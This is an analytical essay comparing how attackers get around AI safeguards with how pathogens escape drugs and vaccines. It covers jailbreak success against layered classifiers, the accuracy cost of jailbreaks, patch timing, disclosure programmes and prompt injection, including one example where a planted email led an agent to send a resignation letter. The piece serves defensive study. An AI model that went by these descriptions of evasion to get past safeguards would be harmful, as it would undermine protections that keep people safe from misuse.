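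The more variants attackers can try, the higher a barrier needs to be. A person with untreated HIV produces billions of new virus particles a day, so even a one-in-a-billion mutation will turn up quickly. Someone who tries 200,000 variants of a jailbreak should expect about two successes if one in 100,000 works, and almost certainly none if only one in a billion does. Automation makes it easier to try many variants, which lowers the protection a given barrier offers.

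These figures come from treating each attempt as a random draw, but skilled attackers learn from their failures. The calculation is therefore better for comparing sets of safeguards than for predicting how long one set will last.

### Which safeguards fail together

The chance that two safeguards both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails on attacks that got past the first. Developers often know how often each safeguard fails across all attacks, but for this calculation they need the second safeguard's failure rate on the harder attacks that the first missed. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks will get past both. If testers found that 5% did, the second safeguard would be missing half of the attacks that got past the first.

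Safeguards can have weaknesses in common for several reasons:

| What the safeguards share | Why they may fail together |
|---|---|
| Training data | Neither has learned to recognise a kind of attack that the data lack |
| Base model | Both misinterpret the same unusual text |
| Written rules | Both allow a dangerous request that the rules overlook |
| A partial view of the conversation | Each examines a part that looks harmless without the rest |

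Anthropic's first classifier system used one classifier to screen requests and another to screen the model's answers. Some attacks got past both by making each half of the exchange seem harmless on its own. Anthropic later switched to a classifier that reads the request and the answer together.

Shared training methods can have a similar effect. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that might cause them to fail. Training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and training a strong model with a weaker one as its supervisor shared almost all their failure conditions, because they rely on the same basic training process. The analysis is theoretical and concerns AI systems that might develop dangerous aims, rather than people who misuse AI. Still, it is a good reason to test different kinds of fine-tuning before counting them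 as separate layers of protection.

Few studies have measured the extent to which real safeguards fail together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors on about 7,000 stored exchanges in which people had tried to jailbreak a model. Two were separate language models that read the text of a conversation. A third was a probe, a simple calculation on the activity inside the protected model as it processes that text.

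The probe's scores agreed less closely with an external classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Pairing the probe with one external classifier stopped more attacks and used less compute than pairing the two external classifiers. All three detectors were trained on the same kind of data, so safeguards that share training data don't always miss the same attacks. What a safeguard examines also seems to affect which attacks it misses.

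The result shows that the probe and the classifier come closer to failing independently than two external classifiers do, but not that their failures are fully independent. The attacks were also a fixed collection that nobody had adapted to this combination. Researchers who attack layered safeguards report that the layers do not always fail independently.

Account monitoring is probably the layer that differs most from the others, but its independence depends on how the company runs it. If staff review only the accounts a classifier has flagged, the monitoring will miss whatever the classifier misses.

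### When a costly escape still pays

A variant benefits from escaping only if it gains more than it loses. Suppose a vaccine blocks 90% of a virus's transmission, and a variant escapes the vaccine completely but spreads only half as well as the original among unvaccinated people. Among vaccinated people, the variant spreads five times as well as the original. If the two groups mix evenly, and infection with one strain gives no immunity to the other, the variant does better overall once more than about 56% of people are vaccinated. A disadvantage that holds a variant back when few people are vaccinated may not be enough to do so as more people are vaccinated.

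Nearly all users of an AI model face the same safeguards, which is like having everyone vaccinated. An undisguised dangerous request gets the attacker nothing, so even a jailbreak that badly damages the model's answers may be an improvement. What can make it pointless is a good alternative, such as a weaker model with no safeguards. If the unprotected model would be worth *V* to an attacker, the jailbreak removes a share *c* of that value, and the best alternative is worth *A*, the jailbreak is worth using only if

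*V*(1 − *c*) > *A*.

If attackers have an alternative that is 80% as good as the unprotected model, for instance, a jailbreak that reduces the model's performance by more than 20% isn't worth using. This performance loss therefore deters attackers most when the model is only slightly better than what they can already get.

Mutations that help HIV escape a drug can also do the virus great harm, though that harm can shrink. *In vivo mutation rates and the landscape of fitness costs of HIV-1* looked for known drug-resistance mutations in virus from ten patients. Most did not appear at all, which suggests that they harm the virus when no drug is present.

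But other mutations can make up for the damage. *Predominance of positive epistasis among drug resistance-associated mutations in HIV-1 protease* measured how well thousands of variants of one HIV protein worked. Most of the resistance mutations made the virus reproduce less well, but combinations generally did less harm than their separate effects would suggest. This also makes resistance harder to lose, because a virus that loses one of the mutations may reproduce less well than one that keeps them all.

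The same mutation can also weaken some viruses much more than others. *Preexisting compensatory amino acids compromise fitness costs* tested a mutation that helps HIV escape immune cells. It weakened four strains of the virus by different amounts, and in one patient's virus, other changes had fully offset the weakening. A defender who measures how much escape weakens the first variant soon after it appears may therefore overestimate how long that weakness will hold the variant back.

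### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured a similar cost in language models. It takes rare expertise to judge whether a jailbroken model has given good instructions for something dangerous. The researchers avoided this problem by using questions in mathematics and biology with known answers. They made models refuse these harmless questions, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak removes:

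jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

The accuracy when jailbroken covers only questions that the model answered, so a jailbreak that rarely works can still have a low tax.

The eight jailbreaks in the study differed greatly in how much they reduced a model's accuracy. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, reduced one Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics from 94% to roughly 8%. A few others had almost no effect on accuracy. Jailbreaks with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts, so a high success rate is little evidence that the answers are useful.

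Anthropic found a similar effect in Claude Opus 4, a much stronger model. It normally scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but one jailbreak cut the score to 32% and another to 49%. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. The first jailbreak removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half. Anthropic was more worried by the difference between the two than reassured by the average loss, because the difference suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that lower the score even less. An attacker can also try several jailbreaks and keep the one that gives the best answers.

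### Stronger models lose less

Newer measurements suggest the worry was justified. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they asked the questions in ten ways and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might.

Jailbreaking reduced the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, by 33.1% on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% when it had as much time as possible to reason. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still had a higher average score on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had without a jailbreak. An attacker who could choose between them would therefore do better with the jailbroken Opus 4.6 than with an unprotected model at the level of Sonnet 4.5.

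Much of the improvement comes from a better understanding of disguised requests. Most of the 28 jailbreaks put the question into some kind of code, which weaker models often misread. Stronger models usually recover the question and can answer it almost as well as if the attacker had asked it plainly. This is a problem for developers, because the ability that makes a model more useful also improves its answers to jailbreaks.

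Nikolić and colleagues had found no such trend. In their tests, the largest Llama 3.1 model generally lost about the same amount of accuracy as far smaller ones. But all of those models date from 2024, and the two studies used mostly different jailbreaks, so both findings could be correct. The newer study is the better guide to current models. Anthropic has since released even stronger models, which may lose even less accuracy.

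Anthropic's classifiers blocked most of the 28 jailbreaks nearly every time. Some of those that often got through reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The exception was the automated technique that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026, which got past the classifiers for at least 92% of a small set of harmful test requests and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Versions of this technique that were better at avoiding the classifier did no more damage to the answers. Measles, by contrast, seems unable to escape immunity without severely weakening itself.

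Premise 4 therefore fails for many jailbreaks but holds for the best ones, at least when the attacker wants answers to separate questions. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax to argue that a model is safe unless they have measured it for that model, jailbreak and task. They tested only Claude models, using harmless questions, so the loss could differ for dangerous requests or other companies' models.

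Longer tasks may be harder for attackers. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave an agentic biology task to a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. Some of the same jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. They suggest that small reasoning errors build up across steps. If a jailbreak made each of 50 steps 2% less likely to succeed, and every step had to succeed, the chance of finishing would fall by about 64%. But an attacker who can recognise a failed step can repeat it, so the loss should be greatest for people who lack the knowledge to check the model's work.

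## How fast attackers adapt and defenders respond

A jailbreak that leaves a model's answers intact helps attackers only while it keeps working. If a developer blocked every new technique within an hour of its first use, few people would gain much from one. Premise 5 of the arms-race argument is that defenders can't keep up because working variants appear and spread faster than defenders respond. Whether this is true depends on how often new techniques appear and how long each one keeps working.

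### What sets the pace of escape in pathogens

A pathogen escapes a drug or vaccine sooner when its population is large, when each copy is more likely to carry an escape mutation, and when the mutated form spreads easily to new hosts. If *N* copies form and each has a chance *u* of carrying an escape mutation, the expected number of escape mutants is *N* × *u*. If that chance is one in 100 million, a billion copies should produce about ten escape mutants, while a million copies should produce 0.01 on average, which means about a 1% chance of getting any.

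Kennedy and Read use this reasoning to explain part of the difference between drugs and vaccines. An infection usually starts with a few virus particles or bacteria, which multiply for hours or days before the person feels ill. Doctors mostly wait for symptoms before giving drugs, to limit costs and side effects. By then the population inside the patient may be enormous and may already include resistant mutants. A vaccinated person's immune system attacks while the population is still small. In rodents, a tuberculosis vaccine cut the peak number of bacteria 100-fold to 100,000-fold. In monkeys, a measles vaccine cut the amount of virus at least 1,000-fold.

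Early treatment also reduces the advantage of partial resistance. In a patient who starts treatment late, a partly resistant strain survives the drug longer than an ordinary one, so it can infect more people. Starting early enough may keep both strains from multiplying enough to infect anyone else.

The HIV drug zidovudine routinely led to resistance when doctors gave it on its own to people who already had HIV. When health workers took it early, after accidental exposure to the virus, it reduced their risk of infection fivefold, and where it prevented infection, the virus had no chance to evolve.

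However, giving a drug to healthy people in advance can help a resistant strain spread if it is already circulating. Similarly, testing a model before release does little against a technique that attackers already have and testers don't think to try.

### Attempts, feedback and sharing

The number of attempts is the closest AI counterpart to population size, and sharing attacks is the counterpart of transmission. Feedback acts like a higher mutation rate, because an attacker who can see why an attempt failed makes better guesses next time.

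| What speeds up escape in pathogens | AI counterpart | How developers can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A large population | Many attempts | Ban accounts and limit the number of requests |
| A good supply of useful mutations | Informative feedback | Reveal little about why a request failed |
| Easy transmission | Sharing of techniques | Detect a technique before many people copy it |

Account bans limit how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, closing the account after 10 attempts instead of 100 cuts the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 63% to about 10%.

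Some of the best published evidence on bans comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). From May 2025, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for universal jailbreaks that got past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI turned off account bans so that the testers could work faster. After several rounds of testing and fixing, developing a universal jailbreak triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably notice an ordinary user doing the same thing and eventually ban them. This is a prediction, since bans were off during the testing, and it does not separate the effect of bans from that of request limits.

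A ban is less useful if the attacker can come back. The safety bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 rewards people who report ways to evade suspensions and bans (OpenAI, 2026). After developing its automated jailbreak technique, the UK AI Security Institute advised developers to monitor for suspicious patterns across many requests, because defences that examine one interaction at a time have difficulty stopping the technique.

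Feedback is harder to restrict without annoying honest users. Anthropic notifies users when it blocks a Fable 5 request, which helps programmers understand why a different model is answering but also lets attackers know that their attempt failed.

Attackers can begin sharing techniques almost as soon as a product launches. OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, in October 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that month that several people had already posted working prompt injections on social media. Techniques may also spread through organized training. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram teaches its members to jailbreak models. Developers can see public posts, so a technique that circulates only within a closed group may keep working much longer, though it reaches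 fewer attackers.

### How often is at least one technique open?

A simple formula combines the attackers' pace with the defenders'. Suppose new techniques arrive at random, one every *T* days on average, and the developer closes each one *L* days after it arrives. At any moment, a working technique exists if at least one has arrived in the previous *L* days. The average number of arrivals in that period is *L*/*T*, and when arrivals are random, the chance that there were none is e^(−*L*/*T*). The share of time during which at least one technique is open is therefore

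1 − e^(−*L*/*T*).

If a new attack technique appears every ten days on average and the developer takes three days to patch it, at least one technique is unpatched about 26% of the time. If techniques appear every two days, that rises to about 78%.

| Average time between new techniques | Closed in 1 day | Closed in 3 days | Closed in 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3% | 10% | 37% |
| 10 days | 10% | 26% | 75% |
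| 2 days | 39% | 78% | 99.9% |

Exposure depends only on the ratio between the time developers take to close a technique and the time attackers take to find a new one. If attackers start finding techniques five times as fast, the developer has to close them five times as fast to keep exposure the same. Even if attackers find a new technique only every ten days, the developer would have to close each one in about 12 hours to get exposure down to 5%.

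The lag starts when an attacker first has the technique, which may be long before the developer hears of it. The formula still works if the lag varies, with *L* as the average, so a few slow fixes can leave a developer exposed most of the time even if it fixes the rest quickly. Suppose a developer closes nine techniques out of ten within a day but takes 300 days to close the tenth, because attackers kept it to themselves. The average lag is then about 31 days. With a new technique every ten days, at least one would be open 95% of the time, compared with 10% if the developer closed them all within a day.

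Expert hours give a rough estimate of *T*. If finding a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 expert hours, and attackers together put in 100 hours a day, they should find one about every ten days. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of human attacks on one classifier system. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that consistently drew out detailed answers to all their test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a rate as high as one such jailbreak per 570 hours. At 100 hours a day, attackers would then find one about every six days, although the true interval could be far longer.

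The formula overstates the danger from any one attacker, who won't hear of every technique. It also leaves out what attackers can do while a technique still works. Three days is plenty to get one dangerous answer, but it may be too short for a project that needs weeks of help, unless the attacker can switch to a new technique when one is patched. New techniques may also arrive in bursts, such as after a model launch, so exposure could be much higher in some weeks than in others.

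### Blocking a class of attacks after one example

Developers can lower exposure by blocking attack techniques sooner or by making each fix cover more of the later variants. Peng and colleagues tried to do both in *Rapid Response*. They proposed that developers focus less on building a model that resists every jailbreak and more on spotting new jailbreaks and quickly blocking similar ones.

One paper tested defences against six published attack strategies, giving each defence a few successful examples. In a step the paper calls "proliferation", a language model then wrote 1,000 imitations for each strategy, copying the style of an example but asking for different harmful things. The best defence fine-tuned a small classifier on these imitations, mixed with harmless requests, to block similar attacks before they reached the main model.

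After the defence was given one example of each attack strategy, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for new attempts of the same kind, averaged over three language models. For altered versions that were new to the defence, the average fall was more than 15-fold.

Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the classifier trained on repeated copies of the original examples instead, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with all the imitations. A defence that searched for fixed patterns in the text also worked well against the original attacks, but weakened much more against the altered ones. The best defence refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, though Peng and colleagues caution that this is partly because the classifier had trained on harmless requests from the same collection they used in the test.

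The 15-fold figure is further evidence that Premise 2 is too strong, but it is weaker evidence about Premise 5. The researchers did not adjust the altered attacks to the retrained classifier, and Google's tests on Gemini showed how much protection can shrink when attackers do adjust. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the method may find ways to exploit it. They also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and they measured how many examples a defence needs, not how many hours a company takes to get a fix to users.

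*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) came a little closer to measuring speed. It updated a guard model as new types of jailbreak arrived, and the model reached its best protection after a median of 2 training updates, with a range of 2 to 38. More complex attacks took more updates. The model still classified familiar prompts well, with a median F1 score, which counts both missed attacks and false alarms, of 85%. If so few updates are enough, most of the delay in practice probably comes from finding the attack and checking the fix.

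*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a similar method in a live service. A small guard model screens real traffic while another system monitors for new forms of jailbreak and new kinds of harmful content, then retrains the guard. The paper covers six rounds of updates. Each version of the guard also helps filter the training data for the next, which focuses training on the guard's current weak points but could also pass on mistakes the guard fails to detect.

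### Finding attacks before outsiders do

OpenAI continuously looks for and fixes prompt injection vulnerabilities in the Atlas agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections. The attacker tries each idea in a simulator, sees how the agent would reason and act, and revises the attack several times. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker gets better feedback than they do. In one demonstration, the user asked only for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

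When the attacker finds a new class of injection, OpenAI trains the agent to ignore it and may also change other safeguards, such as monitoring. After one such discovery, OpenAI updated the agent for all Atlas users in December 2025. OpenAI feeds attacks it sees in real use into the same process.

Closing techniques before attackers find them is the closest AI equivalent to a vaccine's early start, since attackers never get to use those techniques. Suppose attackers would normally find a new technique every two days on average, but the developer finds and closes four out of five first. Attackers then get one every ten days. If each technique they find works for three days before the developer closes it, exposure falls from 78% to 26%.

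OpenAI doesn't estimate what share of attacks it finds first, but it says its automated attacker found strategies that had not come up in human testing or outside reports. This shows that the program can find new attacks, but it may also mean that the program and human attackers tend to find different ones. If so, patching the attacks the program finds would remove fewer of the attacks that humans would find.

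OpenAI has since made its search for universal jailbreaks much larger. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics processors for this automated search, which continues after release. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, adds a fix and tests again. It also launched GPT-5.6 Sol with cyber safeguards that block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Starting strict gives attackers fewer early successes to build on, but it also burdens harmless users. OpenAI plans to reduce that burden as it learns from real use.

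### How long fixes take

Companies have published few response times. The fastest is for ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. In July 2025, researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, found two software vulnerabilities in it and combined them with a hijacking of the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. However, the attack relied partly on ordinary software flaws, which programmers can often correct faster than a company can retrain a model.

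OpenAI's work with UK AISI ran at a slower pace. The two teams met roughly once a week from May to August 2025, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product changes, others to changes in policy enforcement, and others to more classifier training. By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Anthropic's Fable 5 patch took 18 days, including government review.

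For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to damage a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Neither promise includes a deadline for a complete fix.

Every measured case began with a cooperative tester telling the company what they had found. The published times therefore leave out how long a technique works before anyone reports it, which may be most of the delay in cases of criminal use. Premise 5 looks false for techniques that friendly testers find first and developers fix promptly, but there is too little evidence to reject it for techniques that attackers keep secret.

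### Bounties and disclosure

Outside researchers can shorten the lag if companies accept their reports. Software companies commonly pay bounties for flaws, and researchers often agree to an embargo, keeping the flaw secret while the company prepares a fix. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint project with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explores how far this approach suits AI safeguards.

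Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two agencies broadly welcomed such programmes but warned that sorting through reports can take a lot of work. They advised developers to define clearly what counts as a success, address known weaknesses before opening a programme, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also cautioned that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They listed two open questions: how to fix the reported weaknesses, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models.

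Existing bounty and disclosure programmes have large gaps. In 2024, Anthropic announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open to anyone but pays nothing. OpenAI's public safety bounty accepts prompt injections that hijack an agent at least half the time, but OpenAI covers jailbreaks only in occasional private campaigns. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

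In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety email address, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The company may still have fixed the problem, but outsiders can't tell. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) cites a case study in which even major providers were slow to respond to a report of a language-processing vulnerability.

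Google says it prefers in-product reports because jailbreak fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both views may be partly right. A classifier can quickly learn to stop a known class, as *Rapid Response* found, but making the underlying model resist new classes takes much longer.

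OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers in their bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to sign non-disclosure agreements. These keep attackers from copying a technique before the fix is ready, but they don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The technique could therefore keep working there long after the first company blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a limited embargo and an independent body that would notify all affected companies at once and publish how long each developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks. Both have a professional interest in better reporting channels, because Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers. Even so, published repair times would provide much of the missing evidence on Premise 5.

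### Why developers can't patch released weights

Find-and-fix programmes depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. After releasing a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't replace the copies people have already downloaded. An attacker will keep the vulnerable version and can share it even if the developer withdraws it.

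Once attackers have one good technique for a released model, they can use it for as long as the model is useful, so the lag in the exposure formula never ends. Other ways of slowing attackers also stop working. The developer has no accounts to ban or requests to monitor, and attackers can make unlimited attempts with a full view of the model's internal activity.

Any lasting safeguard therefore has to be in the weights before release and survive whatever users do to them. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* includes an October 2026 assessment of this method in open-weight protein models. The institute found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning, which users can do after downloading the model.

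### What automation changes

Automation speeds up both attack and defence. Programs can now search for universal jailbreaks, generate imitations of a new attack and retrain a classifier on them. If attackers and defenders both became ten times faster, overall exposure would stay the same. It would be 26% whether a new technique appeared every ten days with a lag of three days or every day with a lag of about seven hours. But each opening would be much shorter, which would make long projects harder for attackers who couldn't switch techniques quickly.

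However, defenders may not speed up at every stage. After retraining a classifier, a developer still has to check that it hasn't started blocking too many harmless requests or reopened an old weakness. Some changes also need approval from managers or, as with Fable 5, from a government. As the search for attacks gets faster, these checks and approvals are likely to account for more of the lag.

Competition between companies can also shorten the period before release, when defenders have the greatest advantage. In July 2026, an interviewee in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) said that independent evaluators used to have about five weeks to test a model before launch and now sometimes have as little as five days. Faster tools could make up for some of the lost time, but attackers will be able to exploit any weakness the evaluators miss as soon as the model is released.

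## When partial protection makes matters worse

A patch that attackers soon get past may stop some attacks for a while, but weak defences can also cause new problems. In biology, a vaccine that keeps its recipients alive without stopping transmission can let more harmful strains spread, and one that covers only some strains can make room for the others. In theory, pathogens also adapt fastest to immunity of intermediate strength. These effects have different causes, and the evidence for them varies a lot, in both biology and AI.

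### Marek's disease in vaccinated chickens

Marek's disease is a viral infection of chickens that causes paralysis and tumours. Until the 1950s it rarely killed, but some of today's strains kill every unvaccinated bird. Poultry farmers have vaccinated against it since 1970. The vaccines prevent illness and death, but vaccinated birds can still catch the virus and pass it on, so biologists call these vaccines "leaky".

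A virus that kills quickly normally has little time to spread, but a leaky vaccine removes this limit. Suppose a mild strain infects one new bird a day for 50 days, while a lethal strain infects two a day but kills its host after 10 days. The mild strain infects 50 birds and the lethal one 20. If a vaccine keeps birds alive for 50 days whichever strain they have, the lethal strain infects 100 birds, while the mild one still infects 50.

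*Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) tested this idea by housing infected chickens with healthy, unvaccinated ones. The two most lethal strains killed unvaccinated infected chickens within 10 days, before any of their companions caught the virus. Vaccinated infected chickens lived for at least 30 days, and all of their companions caught the virus and died. A slightly less lethal strain spread even without the vaccine, so only the deadliest strains depended on vaccination to spread. This is not immune escape, because the lethal strains spread without changing their epitopes.

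The experiment shows that vaccination can keep very lethal strains in circulation, but Read and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show where those strains came from. Poultry farming had changed in other ways too. For example, the lifespan of meat chickens had halved, which may also have favoured more lethal strains. The review *Livestock disease resilience* notes that transmission studies have not directly shown vaccines making a virus evolve to be more lethal. It also describes an opposite effect, in which unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill if they caught the virus from vaccinated birds. *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence* links this to the smaller dose of virus that vaccinated birds pass on.

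In *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, Bull and Antia (2022) go further than Read's team by treating the vaccine as the cause of the more lethal virus, but they doubt that many other vaccines would have this effect. A pathogen can adapt to a vaccine by multiplying faster, which makes it more dangerous to unvaccinated hosts, or by escaping immunity, which does not necessarily make it more dangerous. The original theory left out escape. Bull and Antia also find no major increase in how deadly human diseases are after almost a century of vaccination, though whooping cough may have become somewhat more severe. Even with Marek's disease, vaccination has greatly reduced farmers' losses.

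### Do weak patches make attacks more harmful?

No published study appears to show that a weak patch made later attacks on an AI system more harmful. The Marek's effect also requires the safeguard to remove something that normally stops the most harmful attacks from spreading. In AI, the closest candidate is that people report attacks that do obvious damage, and developers then patch them. A safeguard that hid the damage without stopping the attack could therefore let it continue for longer, though nobody seems to have documented a case.

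A reworked jailbreak is more like a pathogen that escapes immunity than one that multiplies faster. The attacker changes the prompt so that the safeguard misses it, which doesn't in itself make the model's answers more dangerous. The jailbreaks that often got past Anthropic's classifiers also varied widely in how much they lowered the quality of the model's answers, so they were not consistently the most useful to attackers.

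However, a patch can make attacks look more harmful by stopping mostly minor ones. Suppose 100 minor attacks each do one unit of harm and five serious ones each do 20. If a patch stops 90 of the minor attacks, the average harm per attack rises from 1.9 units to 7.3, while total harm falls from 200 units to 110. Someone who looked only at the attacks that still succeed might wrongly conclude that the patch had backfired.

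### The pneumococcal types outside the vaccine

The pneumococcus is a bacterium that many people carry harmlessly in the nose and throat. Sometimes it causes invasive disease, such as meningitis or blood poisoning. It has more than 90 types, and the first conjugate vaccine for children, which the UK introduced in 2006, covered seven of them. (A conjugate vaccine attaches part of the bacterium's sugar coat to a protein, so that infants respond to it better.)

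According to *Pneumococcal carriage in children and their household contacts*, those seven types had caused 74% of invasive cases in children under two in England and Wales. Within four years of the vaccine's introduction, cases from these types had dropped by 98% in that age group. They also dropped by 81% in people aged 65 and over, because vaccinated children were less likely to carry these types and pass them on.

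Other types then became more common and caused more disease, which researchers call serotype replacement. *7-Valent Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccination in England and Wales* (Choi, Jit and colleagues, 2011) reports that replacement happened faster in England and Wales than in the United States. Earlier forecasts had relied on the US experience.

Whether replacement cancels out the benefit depends on three quantities. If the covered types cause a share *s* of all disease, the vaccine prevents a share *e* of that, and disease from the other types rises to *m* times its old level, then total disease compared with before is

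*s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)*m*.

The table shows the change in total disease when the vaccine prevents 98% of disease from the types it covers.

| Share of disease from covered types | Other types unchanged | Other types double | Other types triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −49% | +1% | +51% |
| 74% | −73% | −47% | −21% |
| 90% | −88% | −78% | −68% |

At the English share of 74%, disease from the other types would have to rise to about 3.8 times its old level to cancel the benefit. *Serotype-Specific Changes in Invasive Pneumococcal Disease after Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine Introduction* (Feikin, Kagucia and colleagues, 2013) pooled surveillance data from many sites. Seven years after the vaccine was introduced, invasive disease from uncovered types had nearly tripled in young children, but their total invasive disease was still down by about half. The reductions in adults were smaller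 and varied more from place to place.

The types also differ in how readily they cause disease in people who carry them. Flasche, Van Hoek and colleagues, who documented replacement in England in *Effect of Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccination on Serotype-Specific Carriage and Invasive Disease* (2011), call this property invasiveness. If less invasive types take over, disease can fall even though just as many children carry the bacterium.

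Later vaccines cover more types, but *Divergent serotype replacement trends and increasing diversity in pneumococcal disease* finds that replacement reduces the benefit of each expansion. It also finds that different types take over in different countries, which makes it harder to choose which types to add next.

### Does misuse move to other models?

Something similar to replacement can happen within a single AI system. After the first patch to KataGo, the next adversary used the cyclic attack and won almost as often. The patch helped much less than the pneumococcal vaccine because the attack could switch entirely to a weakness the patch didn't cover. A pneumococcus of a covered type usually can't turn into another type, so the uncovered types have to grow from their existing numbers.

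Misuse could also move between systems if people blocked by one company turn to a less protected service or an open-weight model. This seems likely, but there appear to be no public data on how often it happens. A company can close an account without learning what its owner does next, and people who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no central record. To measure displacement, researchers would need to count misuse of less protected models before and after another company tightened its safeguards, much as health agencies kept counting disease caused by types the vaccine did not cover.

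Total harm could fall even with a lot of displacement. Suppose 100 people would misuse a strong model, and a safeguard stops 90 of them. If 60 of those switch to a model that gives them half as much help, total harm falls from 100 units to 40. If all 90 switch, it still falls to 55. The weaker model is much like a less invasive type of pneumococcus. But the benefit shrinks as the alternatives improve, and in hacking the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones.

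Displacement may do other harm that this calculation misses. A company that blocks an attacker can no longer watch what they do, and nobody can recall or patch an open-weight model once the attacker has downloaded it. Blocked attackers might also build better tools together for unprotected models, which would help people who had never tried the protected one. Honest users can leave too. The patched Fable 5 blocked more harmless requests, which gave programmers a reason to switch.

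### Adaptation to middling immunity

In 2004, the biologist Bryan Grenfell and colleagues argued that viruses adapt fastest when immunity is of intermediate strength. *A Mathematical Framework for Predicting Lifestyles of Viral Pathogens* summarises the reasoning. Stronger immunity gives variants that escape it a greater advantage over other viruses, but it also reduces the number of viruses, so escape variants have fewer chances to arise.

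A simple calculation shows why the two effects together produce a peak. Let *x* be the strength of immunity, from 0 to 1. If an escape variant's advantage is proportional to *x* and the number of viruses to 1 − *x*, the rate of adaptation is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). This product is 0.09 when immunity is at 10% or 90% of its maximum, and 0.25 when it is at 50%. Real curves need not be symmetrical, but any curve that combines these effects will tend to peak somewhere in the middle.

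Grenfell's team placed seasonal influenza near the peak and measles at the far end, where immunity is so strong that the virus doesn't adapt. The measles example is less convincing than it looks, because the virus would need several damaging changes to escape even if many more copies were circulating. A laboratory experiment provides clearer evidence. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of pathogen immune-escape* describes how researchers exposed phages to mixtures of resistant and vulnerable bacteria and found that escape was most likely when an intermediate share of the bacteria was resistant. The paper adds that few other studies have measured the curve.

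Nobody seems to have tested whether AI attacks follow the same pattern, though some older results are consistent with it. GPT-3.5 often answered forbidden questions without a jailbreak, so people had little reason to improve their prompts. Well-defended later systems took testers hours to break. But these results come from different systems and attackers, so they can't be combined into a single curve.

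Human attackers also differ from viruses in ways that could remove the peak. Strong immunity automatically reduces the number of viruses, whereas a strong safeguard may lead some people to give up and others to try harder. Attackers can also study the system before any attack has succeeded. If the theory applies, developers should avoid tightening a safeguard in small steps, because each step leaves attackers some successes to learn from. OpenAI took the opposite approach with GPT-5.6 Sol by starting with strict safeguards.

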